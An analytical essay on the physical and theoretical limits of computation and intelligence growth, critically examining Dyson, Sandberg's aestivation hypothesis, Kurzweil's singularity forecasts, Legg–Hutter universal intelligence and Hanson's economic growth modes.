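Before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating, it seemed that life could keep thinking forever on a finite energy supply. In *Time without end* (1979), Dyson proposed that life in an expanding universe could think more and more slowly as its surroundings cooled. It would alternate between active periods and increasingly long hibernation, during which it would radiate away its waste heat.

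Suppose a civilisation uses half of its remaining energy in each active period and then sleeps until the temperature has halved. The second period has half as much energy as the first, but each erasure takes half as much energy, so the civilisation can think just as many thoughts. The same is true of every later period, so the number of thoughts grows without limit while the total energy used never exceeds the original store.

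This scheme fails if the universe has a minimum temperature. Once the universe stops cooling, each period that uses half the energy of the last also contains half as many thoughts, so all later periods together contain only as much thought as the one just finished. Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that any civilisation's total conscious lifetime is therefore finite, though it could be astronomically long. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) adds that at the minimum temperature a living system has nowhere colder to send its waste heat. Dyson's civilisation would then fail even if it still had energy left.

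Sandberg pointed out that Dyson's scheme is also limited by its supply of atoms. A finite region has a finite number of possible states, so a mind confined to it must eventually repeat itself. Even counting the years takes memory that grows with the logarithm of time. Endless new thought would therefore require memory that grows without limit, even in a universe that kept cooling.

### Waiting for a colder universe

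A minimum temperature makes the total amount of computation finite, but a civilisation might still get far more of it by waiting until the universe cools to that minimum. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that this could explain why we see no aliens, since advanced civilisations may have gathered their matter early and then gone dormant. The universe is now at about 3 kelvin and will reach its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough to erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. At that temperature, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would power more computation than the mass-energy of the entire observable universe would now.

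The full factor of 10^30 is practically out of reach because the computers warm themselves. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation 50 million parsecs in radius, which a signal would take 326 million years to cross. Even at that size, using a single watt would keep it at 2.8 × 10^−11 kelvin, far above the temperature floor. At 10^−30 kelvin, radiating away the heat from erasing one bit would take about 10^17 years.

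If protons decay after about 10^33 years, the civilisation has to use up its energy by then, so it cannot run colder than 7.6 millionths of a kelvin. At that temperature it could perform about 10^90 erasures, about 400,000 times as many as the same energy would allow at 3 kelvin. This is a large gain but far short of a factor of 10^30. (The paper gives 10^80 erasures, which does not follow from its own power and temperature.) Running at a hundred-millionth of a kelvin would allow 10^93 erasures but would take more than 10^44 years. Cooling and time limit the computation much more than the supply of energy does.

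Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that there is no need to wait. The Landauer limit is the price of pushing entropy into surroundings at temperature *T*. Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed that the surroundings must be the cosmic background, but today's universe is full of hot and cold objects that can absorb entropy themselves. Consider two bodies with equal heat capacity *C* and temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$. An ideal engine running between them can power

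$$N = \frac{C}{k\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{(T_1+T_2)^2}{4\,T_1T_2}$$

erasures before their temperatures become equal. The background temperature does not appear in this formula, so waiting for it to fall gains nothing. What the civilisation uses up is negentropy, the gap between the entropy that matter has and the most it could have. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of information at any temperature.

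Waiting helps only once everything the civilisation controls has reached a common temperature. Suppose all its matter is at 3 kelvin and the background then cools to 0.003 kelvin. A civilisation that waits can perform about 992 *C*/(*k* ln 2) erasures, while one that exploits each tiny temperature difference as it appears can perform almost none. Even then, according to Bennett and colleagues, the civilisation could, instead of waiting, enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated container and use it as a new cold body. It could repeat this for as long as it could obtain more matter.

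If Bennett and colleagues are right, computation is limited by how much matter a civilisation controls, and the cooling of the universe is another reason to control as much matter as possible. Their argument is a strong reply to the claim that waiting is necessary, but it does not show that a civilisation could do all its computing quickly. They note that running operations faster wastes more negentropy through friction. They also leave out the thinning of the background radiation and the limits of insulation, and they are unsure whether the remaining advantage of waiting would hold in a more realistic model.

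## Kurzweil's forecast that intelligence will fill the universe

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to run into some of these physical limits within two centuries. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, dates the singularity to 2045 and describes what follows in much more detail than Good or Vinge did. He expects computing to spread first through nearby matter and energy until it uses them about as well as physics allows. Early in the twenty-second century it exhausts the solar system, after which it can grow mainly by moving outwards. In the last stage, which he calls the Sixth Epoch, intelligence fills the universe. He also says that growth will end, because computation will "hit a wall during the twenty-second century. (But what a wall!)"

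### The law of accelerating returns

The dates depend on Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the idea that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the technology gets cheaper exponentially. Any single technology improves slowly at first, then speeds up and levels off, but then another takes over. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. He thought the overall growth was doubly exponential. In a talk, *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002), he said that the computing power a dollar buys took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and less than one year by the time of the talk.

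AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. He projects that by the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy 10^26 calculations per second (cps), his estimate for all living human brains together. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's purchases will add 10^35 cps, a billion times as much as those brains. The date depends on his choice of a billionfold increase, since the curve itself does not change in 2045. On his own projections, a millionfold increase would have put the singularity about four years earlier.

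The table shows the book's figures for how much computing a thousand dollars buys, and the average doubling time that each step implies (taking "early 2030s" as 2032 and "mid-2040s" as 2045).

| Year | cps for $1,000 | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | |
| 2000 | 10^8 | 28 months |
| Early 2030s | 10^17 | 13 months |
| Mid-2040s | 10^26 | 5 months |
| 2080 | 10^42 | 8 months |
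| 2100 | 10^60 | 4 months |

The doubling time gets longer between the 2040s and 2080, so the projections don't lie on one double exponential.

The actual trend has been slower than the 2005 book predicted. Kurzweil (2024) reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that the doubling time is about sixteen months. The 2005 book put the doubling time at one year and predicted that it would keep falling. The new book's introduction calls the long-term growth exponential, which appears as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

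If a thousand dollars bought 10^8 cps in 2000 and that amount doubled every sixteen months, it would buy about 10^31 cps in 2100 instead of 10^60. A trillion dollars would buy about 4 × 10^39, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil expects from a single kilogram of matter. At that rate, computing wouldn't come close to using up the solar system this century, and a trillion dollars wouldn't buy 10^60 cps until about 2190.

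Kurzweil still keeps the date of 2045, though he now describes it as the year by which people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by merging with AI. He also keeps the Sixth Epoch, in which intelligence turns ordinary matter into computronium. The newer book's opening chapter mentions this in one sentence, whereas the 2005 book spent much of a chapter on it. The newer book's chapter titles are about intelligence, identity, jobs, health and danger, but not the cosmos.

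### A kilogram of rock

Kurzweil uses two figures for what a kilogram of matter can do. The upper one, about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, is Lloyd's limit. (He gives the formula as π times energy divided by Planck's constant. Lloyd's has 4 instead of π, so Kurzweil's version would give 4.3 × 10^50.)

Kurzweil himself calculates the lower figure, 10^42 cps for a "cold" computer, starting with an ordinary rock, which has about 10^25 atoms per kilogram. He says the rock holds 10^27 bits of memory and that each bit changes about 10^15 times a second through electromagnetic interactions. Multiplying the number of bits by that rate gives 10^42. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is 10^40 because he allowed only one bit per atom.

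Kurzweil's extra factor of 100 comes from an experiment at the University of Oklahoma that stored 1,024 bits using a molecule with 19 hydrogen atoms. That is 54 bits per atom, which he rounds up. The experiment probably doesn't support this figure. Nineteen nuclei with two spin directions each have 2^19 joint states, so nobody could read more than 19 bits from the spins of one such molecule. Magnetic resonance measures the combined signal of a huge number of identical molecules, and the 1,024 bits describe that signal. Lloyd's 10^40 is therefore the safer number, although a factor of 100 matters little here.

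Heat matters much more. Kurzweil points out that the rock needs no energy and gives off no appreciable heat, and he infers that a well-organised rock could compute at the same rate without either. But a computer, unlike an ordinary rock, has to control what its atoms do and correct their errors, which means erasing bits. Kurzweil acknowledges this, and gives one error in 10^10 operations as an example. At 10^42 operations a second, that rate would require 10^32 erasures a second. By the Landauer limit, a kilogram at room temperature would then give off at least 290 billion watts. Limiting the heat to three kilowatts would require an error rate of about one in 10^18.

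The figure also holds only if every bit changes at full speed, so a reversible computer that saved energy by running slowly would not reach it.

Kurzweil expects the cold computer to be only a stage. He argues that engineers with 10^42 cps per kilogram will be intelligent enough to work out how to reach 10^43, then 10^44 and so on, until they come very close to Lloyd's limit of about 10^50. He leaves the technical problems between 10^42 and 10^50 outside the scope of the chapter. But the same argument would apply at every step, including those past 10^50, so it can't show how close to the limit the engineers will get.

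### The forecast for 2099

The book contains two totals for computing power at the end of the century. In the *Epilogue*, civilisation has 10^60 cps in 2099. In chapter 6, a thousand dollars buys that much, and the trillion dollars that Kurzweil expects people to spend on computing buys 10^69 cps. The lower total may be a slip, but it is much easier to reach, so testing the forecast against it is more informative.

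At 10^42 cps per kilogram, 10^60 cps takes 10^18 kilograms of matter, about the mass of a rocky asteroid 90 kilometres across. The higher total takes 10^27 kilograms, or about half of Jupiter. This is nearly six times all the solar system's matter outside the Sun that isn't hydrogen or helium, so the builders would have to compute with those gases or mine the Sun. Kurzweil correctly describes the same amount as a twentieth of one percent of the solar system, but the share is that small because the Sun has nearly all the mass.

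These amounts depend almost entirely on how much computation a kilogram of matter can perform, and the designs that Kurzweil cites differ on this by 27 orders of magnitude. He cites Lloyd's laptop, the cold computer, Sandberg's Zeus and Uranos, and a mechanical nanocomputer designed by Eric Drexler that would perform 10^21 cps in a cubic centimetre. The table's figures for Drexler's machine are calculated as if it were solid diamond.

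| Design | cps per kilogram | Matter needed for 10^60 cps |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's laptop | 5 × 10^50 | 2 million tonnes |
| Cold computer | 10^42 | an asteroid 90 km across |
| Zeus, with Kurzweil's figure | 10^36 | a sixth of the Earth |
| Uranos | 10^27 | 500 Suns |
| Drexler's nanocomputer | 3 × 10^23 | nearly 2 million Suns |

Kurzweil's figure for Zeus is 12 orders of magnitude above Sandberg's, apparently because Kurzweil counts many processors in each node. With Drexler's nanocomputer, which Kurzweil calls a conservative design, the forecast for 2099 would fail for lack of material. The forecast succeeds only if computers get within roughly ten orders of magnitude of Lloyd's limit by the end of the century.

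The energy requirement is even harder to meet. If each calculation erased one bit at room temperature, 10^60 cps would require 2.9 × 10^39 watts. This is 7.5 trillion times the Sun's output and about 70 times the figure Kurzweil gives for the whole galaxy. To run on the Sun alone, the computer could erase a bit in at most one of every 7.5 trillion operations. If it erased one bit per error at Kurzweil's example rate of one error in 10^10 operations, it would still need the output of 750 Suns.

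Even one Sun's energy would be difficult to use. A mass of 10^18 kilograms spread around the Sun at the Earth's distance would form a layer less than two nanometres thick, so the solar collectors would probably need much more material than the computer. A solid asteroid of that mass at room temperature could radiate only about 10^13 watts of heat, which would allow it to erase one bit for every 3 × 10^26 operations, roughly.

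The forecast therefore depends on nearly perfect reversible computing, as Kurzweil more or less acknowledges. He said it is hard to overstate the significance of Fredkin's argument that a computer need not dissipate any energy, then added that errors and output make the reality "slightly more complicated". That description might be fair for a laptop, but at 10^60 cps, errors and output determine whether the machine can exist.

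### Ten billion solar systems

Kurzweil puts the universe's maximum computing capacity at about 10^90 calculations per second and attributes the figure to Lloyd. He says Lloyd used the density of matter, about one hydrogen atom per cubic metre, to work out the universe's total energy, then divided it by Planck's constant. But the energy of 10^80 hydrogen atoms is about 1.5 × 10^70 joules, and dividing that by Planck's constant gives 2 × 10^103 operations per second, 13 orders of magnitude more than 10^90.

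Kurzweil seems to have confused an amount of memory with a speed. Lloyd's 10^90 is a number of bits, as Kurzweil correctly said in 2002. The error also shows in his total for the history of the universe, which is 10^107 calculations, whereas Lloyd's total is 10^120 operations.

His figure for the solar system also suggests that 10^90 cps is too low for the universe. He says the solar system's matter could perform 10^80 cps at Lloyd's limit. A universe limited to 10^90 cps would therefore have the capacity of only ten billion solar systems, but he estimates that our galaxy alone has a hundred billion stars. Correcting the mistake raises the limit in his forecast but hardly changes its dates. If computing doubles every four months, as in the last row of the first table, another 13 orders of magnitude take only 14 years.

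### Leaving the solar system

Kurzweil already counted some outward growth in 2005, when the number of chips was rising by about 8.3% a year. Once intelligence fills the solar system, he expects swarms of self-replicating robots, each a few microns across, to leave it at nearly the speed of light. A few would settle in another planetary system, copy themselves from carbon and other local elements, and receive the rest of their software by radio or light.

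In *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil projected a thousandfold increase per decade over 30 decades and concluded that intelligence could saturate the universe within 300 years. His 2005 book moves the date to well before the end of the twenty-second century. Both dates assume that the speed of light is not a barrier. If it is, he says, saturation will take billions of years.

Growth then reaches its material limit almost at once. If the robots leave in 2110, they can reach about 12,000 stars by 2200, which gives civilisation roughly four more orders of magnitude of matter. Doubling every four months over those 90 years would require 81 orders of magnitude. Kurzweil forecasts that, without faster travel, exponential growth will stop because the reachable material runs out.

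Kurzweil thinks the lack of any sign of other civilisations supports his forecast. He argues that any civilisation with radio would need only a few centuries to start filling its surroundings with computers, and since we see no sign of this, humanity is probably the first. But we would also see no sign of it if civilisations were common and none of them expanded in this way. The lack of signs can't count as evidence for the forecast unless something else shows that intelligence does spread.

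### Two ways past the wall

The *Epilogue* states that the singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation, memory, or any other measurable attribute". Kurzweil compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer cannot easily see. In 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor for our inability to understand such a change with our present intelligence, and added that exponential growth does not imply infinity. The equation he proposed to Moravec likewise gives a finite value for every date.

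Kurzweil allows for two ways of going further. The first is to get around the speed of light. He would bet that someone will manage this within a couple of hundred years, though he calls this speculation. He rules out quantum entanglement because it transmits only randomness. He has more hope for wormholes, shortcuts through space that general relativity permits. In a scheme by the physicist Kip Thorne and two colleagues, engineers enlarge a tiny wormhole and carry one end to the star Vega, 25 light-years away, at 99.995% of the speed of light. The trip takes only three months by the ship's clock, and because the two ends of the wormhole keep the same time, someone on Earth could step through to Vega after three months. But holding a wormhole open would require matter with negative energy, and nobody knows how to make nearly enough of it.

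Kurzweil also considers changing the speed of light. One analysis of a natural nuclear reactor in West Africa suggested that this speed may have risen by 4.5 parts in 100 million over two billion years. He says that the result needs confirmation, but that engineers often take a subtle effect and amplify it. Reaching the most distant visible galaxies in a century would take a speed several hundred million times that of light, an increase about 16 orders of magnitude larger than the reported one.

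The second way is to create and colonise other universes. According to the *Epilogue*, intelligence could then eventually exceed any finite level. Kurzweil says that a mathematical singularity does exactly this, but the comparison is inexact because a plain exponential does too, given enough time. Other universes would remove the limit on growth without making the growth hyperbolic. Kurzweil also undercuts the idea in Chapter 6, where he says that no theory of multiple universes allows communication between them beyond passing on basic laws and constants.

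### Another technology every time

Critics have mostly attacked an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that a new technology will always replace one that has reached its limit. The physicist Paul Davies, reviewing the 2005 book in *Nature*, wrote that exponential growth never lasts. For example, anyone who had extrapolated from the 1969 Moon landing would have predicted large lunar bases, but no successor to the Apollo rockets continued the trend. Modis uses logistic curves to make a similar objection.

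In *Appendix L*, a supplement to his own book, Bess also argues that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice and that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. He starts from Kurzweil's claim that the twentieth century's progress would take 20 years at the pace of the year 2000, and that the next steps of that size take 14 years, then seven, and so on. If each step took half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series, progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil actually makes the milder assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so successive steps take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The total time for these steps grows without limit, so progress does not become infinite at any date in this model, but Bess's practical objection still applies.

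Kurzweil grants that exponential trends reach limits, as the growth of Australia's rabbit population did, but he argues that computing can keep advancing after any one technology reaches its limits. As a technology nears that point, he says, people anticipate it and put more research into a successor. Vacuum tubes kept shrinking until engineers could no longer maintain the vacuum, and by then transistors were already in use in radios. He argues that the remaining physical limits still allow machine intelligence to become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than present-day civilisation.

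The reply is reasonable about the past, but five technologies give only four transitions, and these don't guarantee that a fifth will come on time. In 2002, Kurzweil expected computing to move into the third dimension in 10 or 15 years. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but silicon integrated circuits still do nearly all the world's computing. In 2024, Kurzweil still described the transistor's successors as yet to come.

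Once computer components reach the scale of atoms, there may be no smaller technology to replace them. Kurzweil suggests that computers built from subatomic particles could continue the trend, and recalls that experts once offered proofs that jet aircraft were infeasible. In a dialogue printed in the book, Drexler answers that he knows of no stable particles that could form such small structures outside the enormous pressure of a collapsed star. Even there, he says, the result would be a solid lump, like a metal but a million times denser. Kurzweil concedes that nobody has solved the problem.

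## Hutter's argument that intelligence may have its own ceiling

Kurzweil measures progress towards superhuman intelligence in calculations per second. Hutter's distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion suggests this may be the wrong measure. Intelligence might also have its own maximum, which more matter would not raise.

### Faster minds and faster surroundings

The table covers Hutter's society of software minds in a simulated world again. It adds the case where only their surroundings speed up, and what ordinary humans watching from outside would see. Hutter calls the software minds insiders and the humans outsiders.

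| What speeds up | What changes for insiders | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Minds and surroundings | Nothing, except that the outside world slows down | The same events, only faster |
| Surroundings only | More information for each decision, less time to think about it | Better-informed decisions |
| Minds only | More thought for each decision, less new information | Better-reasoned decisions |

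Speeding up only a mind's surroundings has the same effect as slowing down the mind. Faster surroundings can still help, as when slow colleagues start answering promptly, but a mind with fixed computing power can use only a limited amount of information.

If the whole simulation sped up hyperbolically, the insiders would live through an infinite future in a finite amount of outside time. The outside universe would appear to them to slow to a halt. The outsiders could follow events for a while by replaying recordings in slow motion, but they would eventually lose track. An efficient society would also compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. Possibly neither group would notice an intelligence explosion.

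Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, is more optimistic that the insiders would notice. He thinks some processes would probably stay slow enough for them to use as a comparison, and that better algorithms would change what minds can do as well as how fast they do it. He agrees that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, and would let convention decide which improvements count as intelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives a reason to count speed. He points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would get a higher score.

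### A score with a maximum

To say whether intelligence has a ceiling, Hutter needs a definition of it. He had already proposed one with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, provided that a computer program can describe it. The total reward in each environment is at most 1. The score of an agent π is then

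$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. The weights add up to at most 1, and the score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

Even a perfect agent scores below 1, because some environments limit what anyone can achieve. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, a player who notices can raise their win rate from 32% to 64% by guessing two heads, but further learning can't raise it any higher.

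A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen and gives simpler ones more weight. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment.

AIXI has the best weighted average performance across environments, but it does not do best in every one. In one example, a man offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time. He hands over each note if the player says yes, but shoots anyone who says yes to the 13th. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by then and will die, while a player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive.

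The score is based on turns, not elapsed time, so an agent that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. The definition therefore assumes that speed is separate from intelligence and can't be used as evidence for that assumption. In the real world, an opponent can act or a rock can fall while an agent is still choosing its move.

A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for prediction, because a change of language changes the number of errors only by a constant, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. But for agents that act, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Leike and Hutter called the Legg-Hutter score "entirely subjective".

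For example, Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess. In a language that describes chess in one bit, chess would have a weight of one half, and Deep Blue could score close to 0.5. The score has an upper bound in any language, but how far humans are below that bound depends on the language.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess and Go

Hutter's simplest examples avoid this problem, because there is little dispute about what counts as intelligent in a world that consists of a single game. Tic-tac-toe has about 255,000 possible games, which a computer can check almost instantly, and the best strategy never loses. Once the inhabitants of a tic-tac-toe world have found that strategy, faster computers can't improve their play, so their intelligence stops growing even if their computing speed explodes. Computers have also reached the ceiling in checkers,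 a much harder game that researchers solved in 2007.

Chess has a perfect strategy too, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but this would take far too much computation. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

A rough calculation supports his view. Chess has about 10^45 positions. Storing the correct result for each, at one bit per atomic nucleus, would take about 10^20 kilograms of matter, or a tenth of the dwarf planet Ceres. Go has about 10^170 positions, while Lloyd estimates that all the matter and energy in the universe could hold 10^90 bits. Tic-tac-toe players reach perfect play almost immediately, but Go players would probably run out of matter first. This does not prove that a perfect Go player is impossible, because such a player might not need to store every position.

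### An infinity made by rescaling

Suppose that a chess program's intelligence *I* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, and that *I* rises steadily until it reaches 1 at time *t* = 1. Nothing explodes. Hutter then measures the same program by 1/(1 − *I*):

| *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | infinite |

The new scale has a finite-time singularity, even though the program plays the same moves. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible because it makes a perfect program a thousand times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, rather than infinitely more intelligent.

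Hutter suggests that even in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in intelligence might decide who survives, as split seconds decide races. He admits that this analogy is weak.

Rescaling can also hide exponential growth, as the logarithmic Elo scale does for chess programs. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) accepts that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure, it almost certainly fails on another. He therefore wants a measure of intelligence that fits our intuitions.

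He also gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It relies on one ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of the same ability, and on other abilities that improve along with it. This also seems a better way to think about ceilings, since programming, chess and weather forecasting may have very different ones.

### Limits in intelligence space

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to any upper limit on intelligence. His argument also doesn't need endless growth, only enough steps, perhaps a hundred, to reach a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

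Progress could also get stuck at a local peak, a design that no small change improves even though much better designs exist. Chalmers thinks this is less likely because designs can vary in so many ways, and because designers can leap to a promising design very different from the current one. In Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he describes all the human minds so far as "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. But this variety doesn't rule out a ceiling on intelligence. There are a huge number of ways to play tic-tac-toe, and even the best can only guarantee a draw.

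### Walsh's limits and Yampolskiy's reply

Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, expects machines to become more intelligent than humans but doubts that runaway growth in their intelligence will follow. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he suggests that, besides the limits of physics, intelligence may have limits that emerge from its own complexity. He compares them to Dunbar's number, which puts the limit on stable relationships in a human social group at between 100 and 250. He sees no reason to think that humans are close to such a limit, or that it must be far above us. He adds that computers whose speed grows exponentially can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and that no computer can solve an undecidable problem.

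Yampolskiy had made similar arguments in 2015, but he considers a singularity more likely than Walsh does. He replies that the limits exist but may be so far away that we would never notice them. He adds that a superintelligence need not solve undecidable problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. His suggestion that the physical constants might change faster than intelligence improves is much less convincing. Neither estimates how far away the limits are, so neither can show that the other is wrong.

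Walsh and Yampolskiy also disagree about diminishing returns. Walsh points out that if each improvement is half as large as the last, a system can improve forever without doubling its intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. The table shows both patterns for a system whose first improvement is 10%.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
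|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times | 14,000 times | 2.5 × 10^41 times |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.33 times | 1.67 times | 2.1 times |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

The middle row has no ceiling, so Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics. But it takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to grow tenfold, which in practice would look a lot like a ceiling. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he suspects that the gains would grow instead of shrinking. He says that Alan Turing's advantage over an average person in design ability was relatively small, but it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

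### Where more thinking helps little

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting measurements keeps doubling. Suppose the error doubles every two days and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast lasts 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds another 20 days, and measuring a trillion times more precisely adds 80. Thinking harder about the same measurements doesn't extend the forecast once the forecaster has used all the information in them.

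Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, argues that extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic benefits when an agent tries to predict its rivals. Strictly, this holds for problems where the computation required grows exponentially with problem size, and easier problems give better returns. He concludes that a small lead in predictive power would not be decisive, and that an agent would need an overwhelming lead to be sure of staying ahead.

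Takahashi expects the need to test new hardware to limit the speed of self-improvement, because every physical process takes a certain amount of time. Simulation can be faster than experiment if the physics is already known, but a simulation detailed enough to discover new properties of matter generally runs more slowly than the real process.

A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human would experience a five-year materials test as five million years of waiting. A more intelligent mind could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but it could not make that test finish sooner. Hutter's insiders would never see the result of an outside experiment if their speed became infinite before it ended.

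### How much room there is above humans

Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed. He sees no good argument that this progression ends near the human level. Chess programs now easily beat the best human players, which supports his view by showing that even the champions were well below that game's ceiling.

But success at chess may not carry over to everything else. Legg and Hutter found it hard to say how a human would score on their measure in complex environments, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. Hutter also notes that behaviour that once seemed irrational often turns out to be rational for the right goal. He says humans may already be nearly optimal at achieving their goals, but adds, "I doubt this, but cannot rule it out either."

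If humans are near the ceiling, machines might be faster and better informed without being incomprehensible. Outsiders could follow events inside the simulation by replaying them slowly, as long as their recording equipment kept up. Most singularity forecasts describe a very different future, but this one would not necessarily be mild. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he thinks it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Matching that achievement with human-level minds would take hundreds of them, each running about 160 million times faster than a person.

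The being would also need a lot of hardware, so a low ceiling on intelligence would not end the demand for matter. Hutter expects competition to favour software minds that get as much computing power as they can, until even a large supply becomes scarce. Computation could therefore keep growing until the available matter ran out, long after individual minds had stopped getting more intelligent.

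## Hanson and Karnofsky on running out of atoms

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, measures growth by world product, the market value of everything people produce in a year. This measure doesn't require a definition of intelligence, and it covers a much longer history than computing does. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to two million years of world product. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates combine population figures with rough assumptions about income per person.

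### Three growth modes

A hyperbola like von Foerster's fits this history fairly badly. Hanson's best one becomes infinite in 2004 and misses the data by 10% on average. He cut the error to 1.7% by describing history as a sequence of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time, although this model also has several more numbers to adjust. To join an old mode with output *x* to a new mode with output *y*, he used

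$$C(x,y) = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

The faster mode takes over abruptly if *a* is large and very gradually if *a* is close to zero. The best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the switch from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the switch from farming to industry.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times (compared with animal brain size) |
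| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times |

World product was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the difference to a slow transition that was still under way. His model therefore predicts that growth will pass 5.7% a year around 2020 and keep rising towards 11.6%. Magnus Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, puts recent world growth at about 3%, roughly half its level in the mid-1960s. This part of Hanson's model has done poorly so far.

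Hanson then asked what a fourth mode would look like. If it sped up growth by as much as one of the earlier transitions did, world product would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He called this a remarkably precise estimate, but the precision comes from his choice of formula. When he simply added exponentials, the same reasoning gave doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. In the forum discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one contributor doubted that elaborate mathematics adds much insight here, given how bad the historical data are.

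### Why machine intelligence might start a fourth mode

Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that improving one small sector cannot speed up the whole economy very much. Even radical nanotechnology, he said, would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than a tenth of the American economy. Human labour is different because it receives about two thirds of all income in rich countries, and every sector needs it.

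He expected whole brain emulations, computer models of particular people's scanned brains, to replace human labour. Companies could copy such workers far faster than parents and schools can produce human ones. The workers would get cheaper as computers did, and the growing demand for computers would speed up computer research. None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people.

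The article says that the economy would then double every week to month. But its own numbers, a 15-year doubling time sped up 60 to 250 times, give three weeks to three months. The published range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper much better. Hanson also said on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the magazine's opening was too bold. His last draft said only that such a break "may follow", while the printed version said he expected it.

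### One economy per atom

Hanson does not think growth can continue at even the present rate for very long. In his 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Limits To Growth*, he calculated that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Starting from today's ten billion people, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times as well.

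The first option is impossible under the limits described earlier. A hydrogen atom computing at Lloyd's limit would perform about 9 × 10^23 operations a second. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess for the human brain is 10^15, so one atom could run at most about a billion minds. That is more than 130 orders of magnitude too few.

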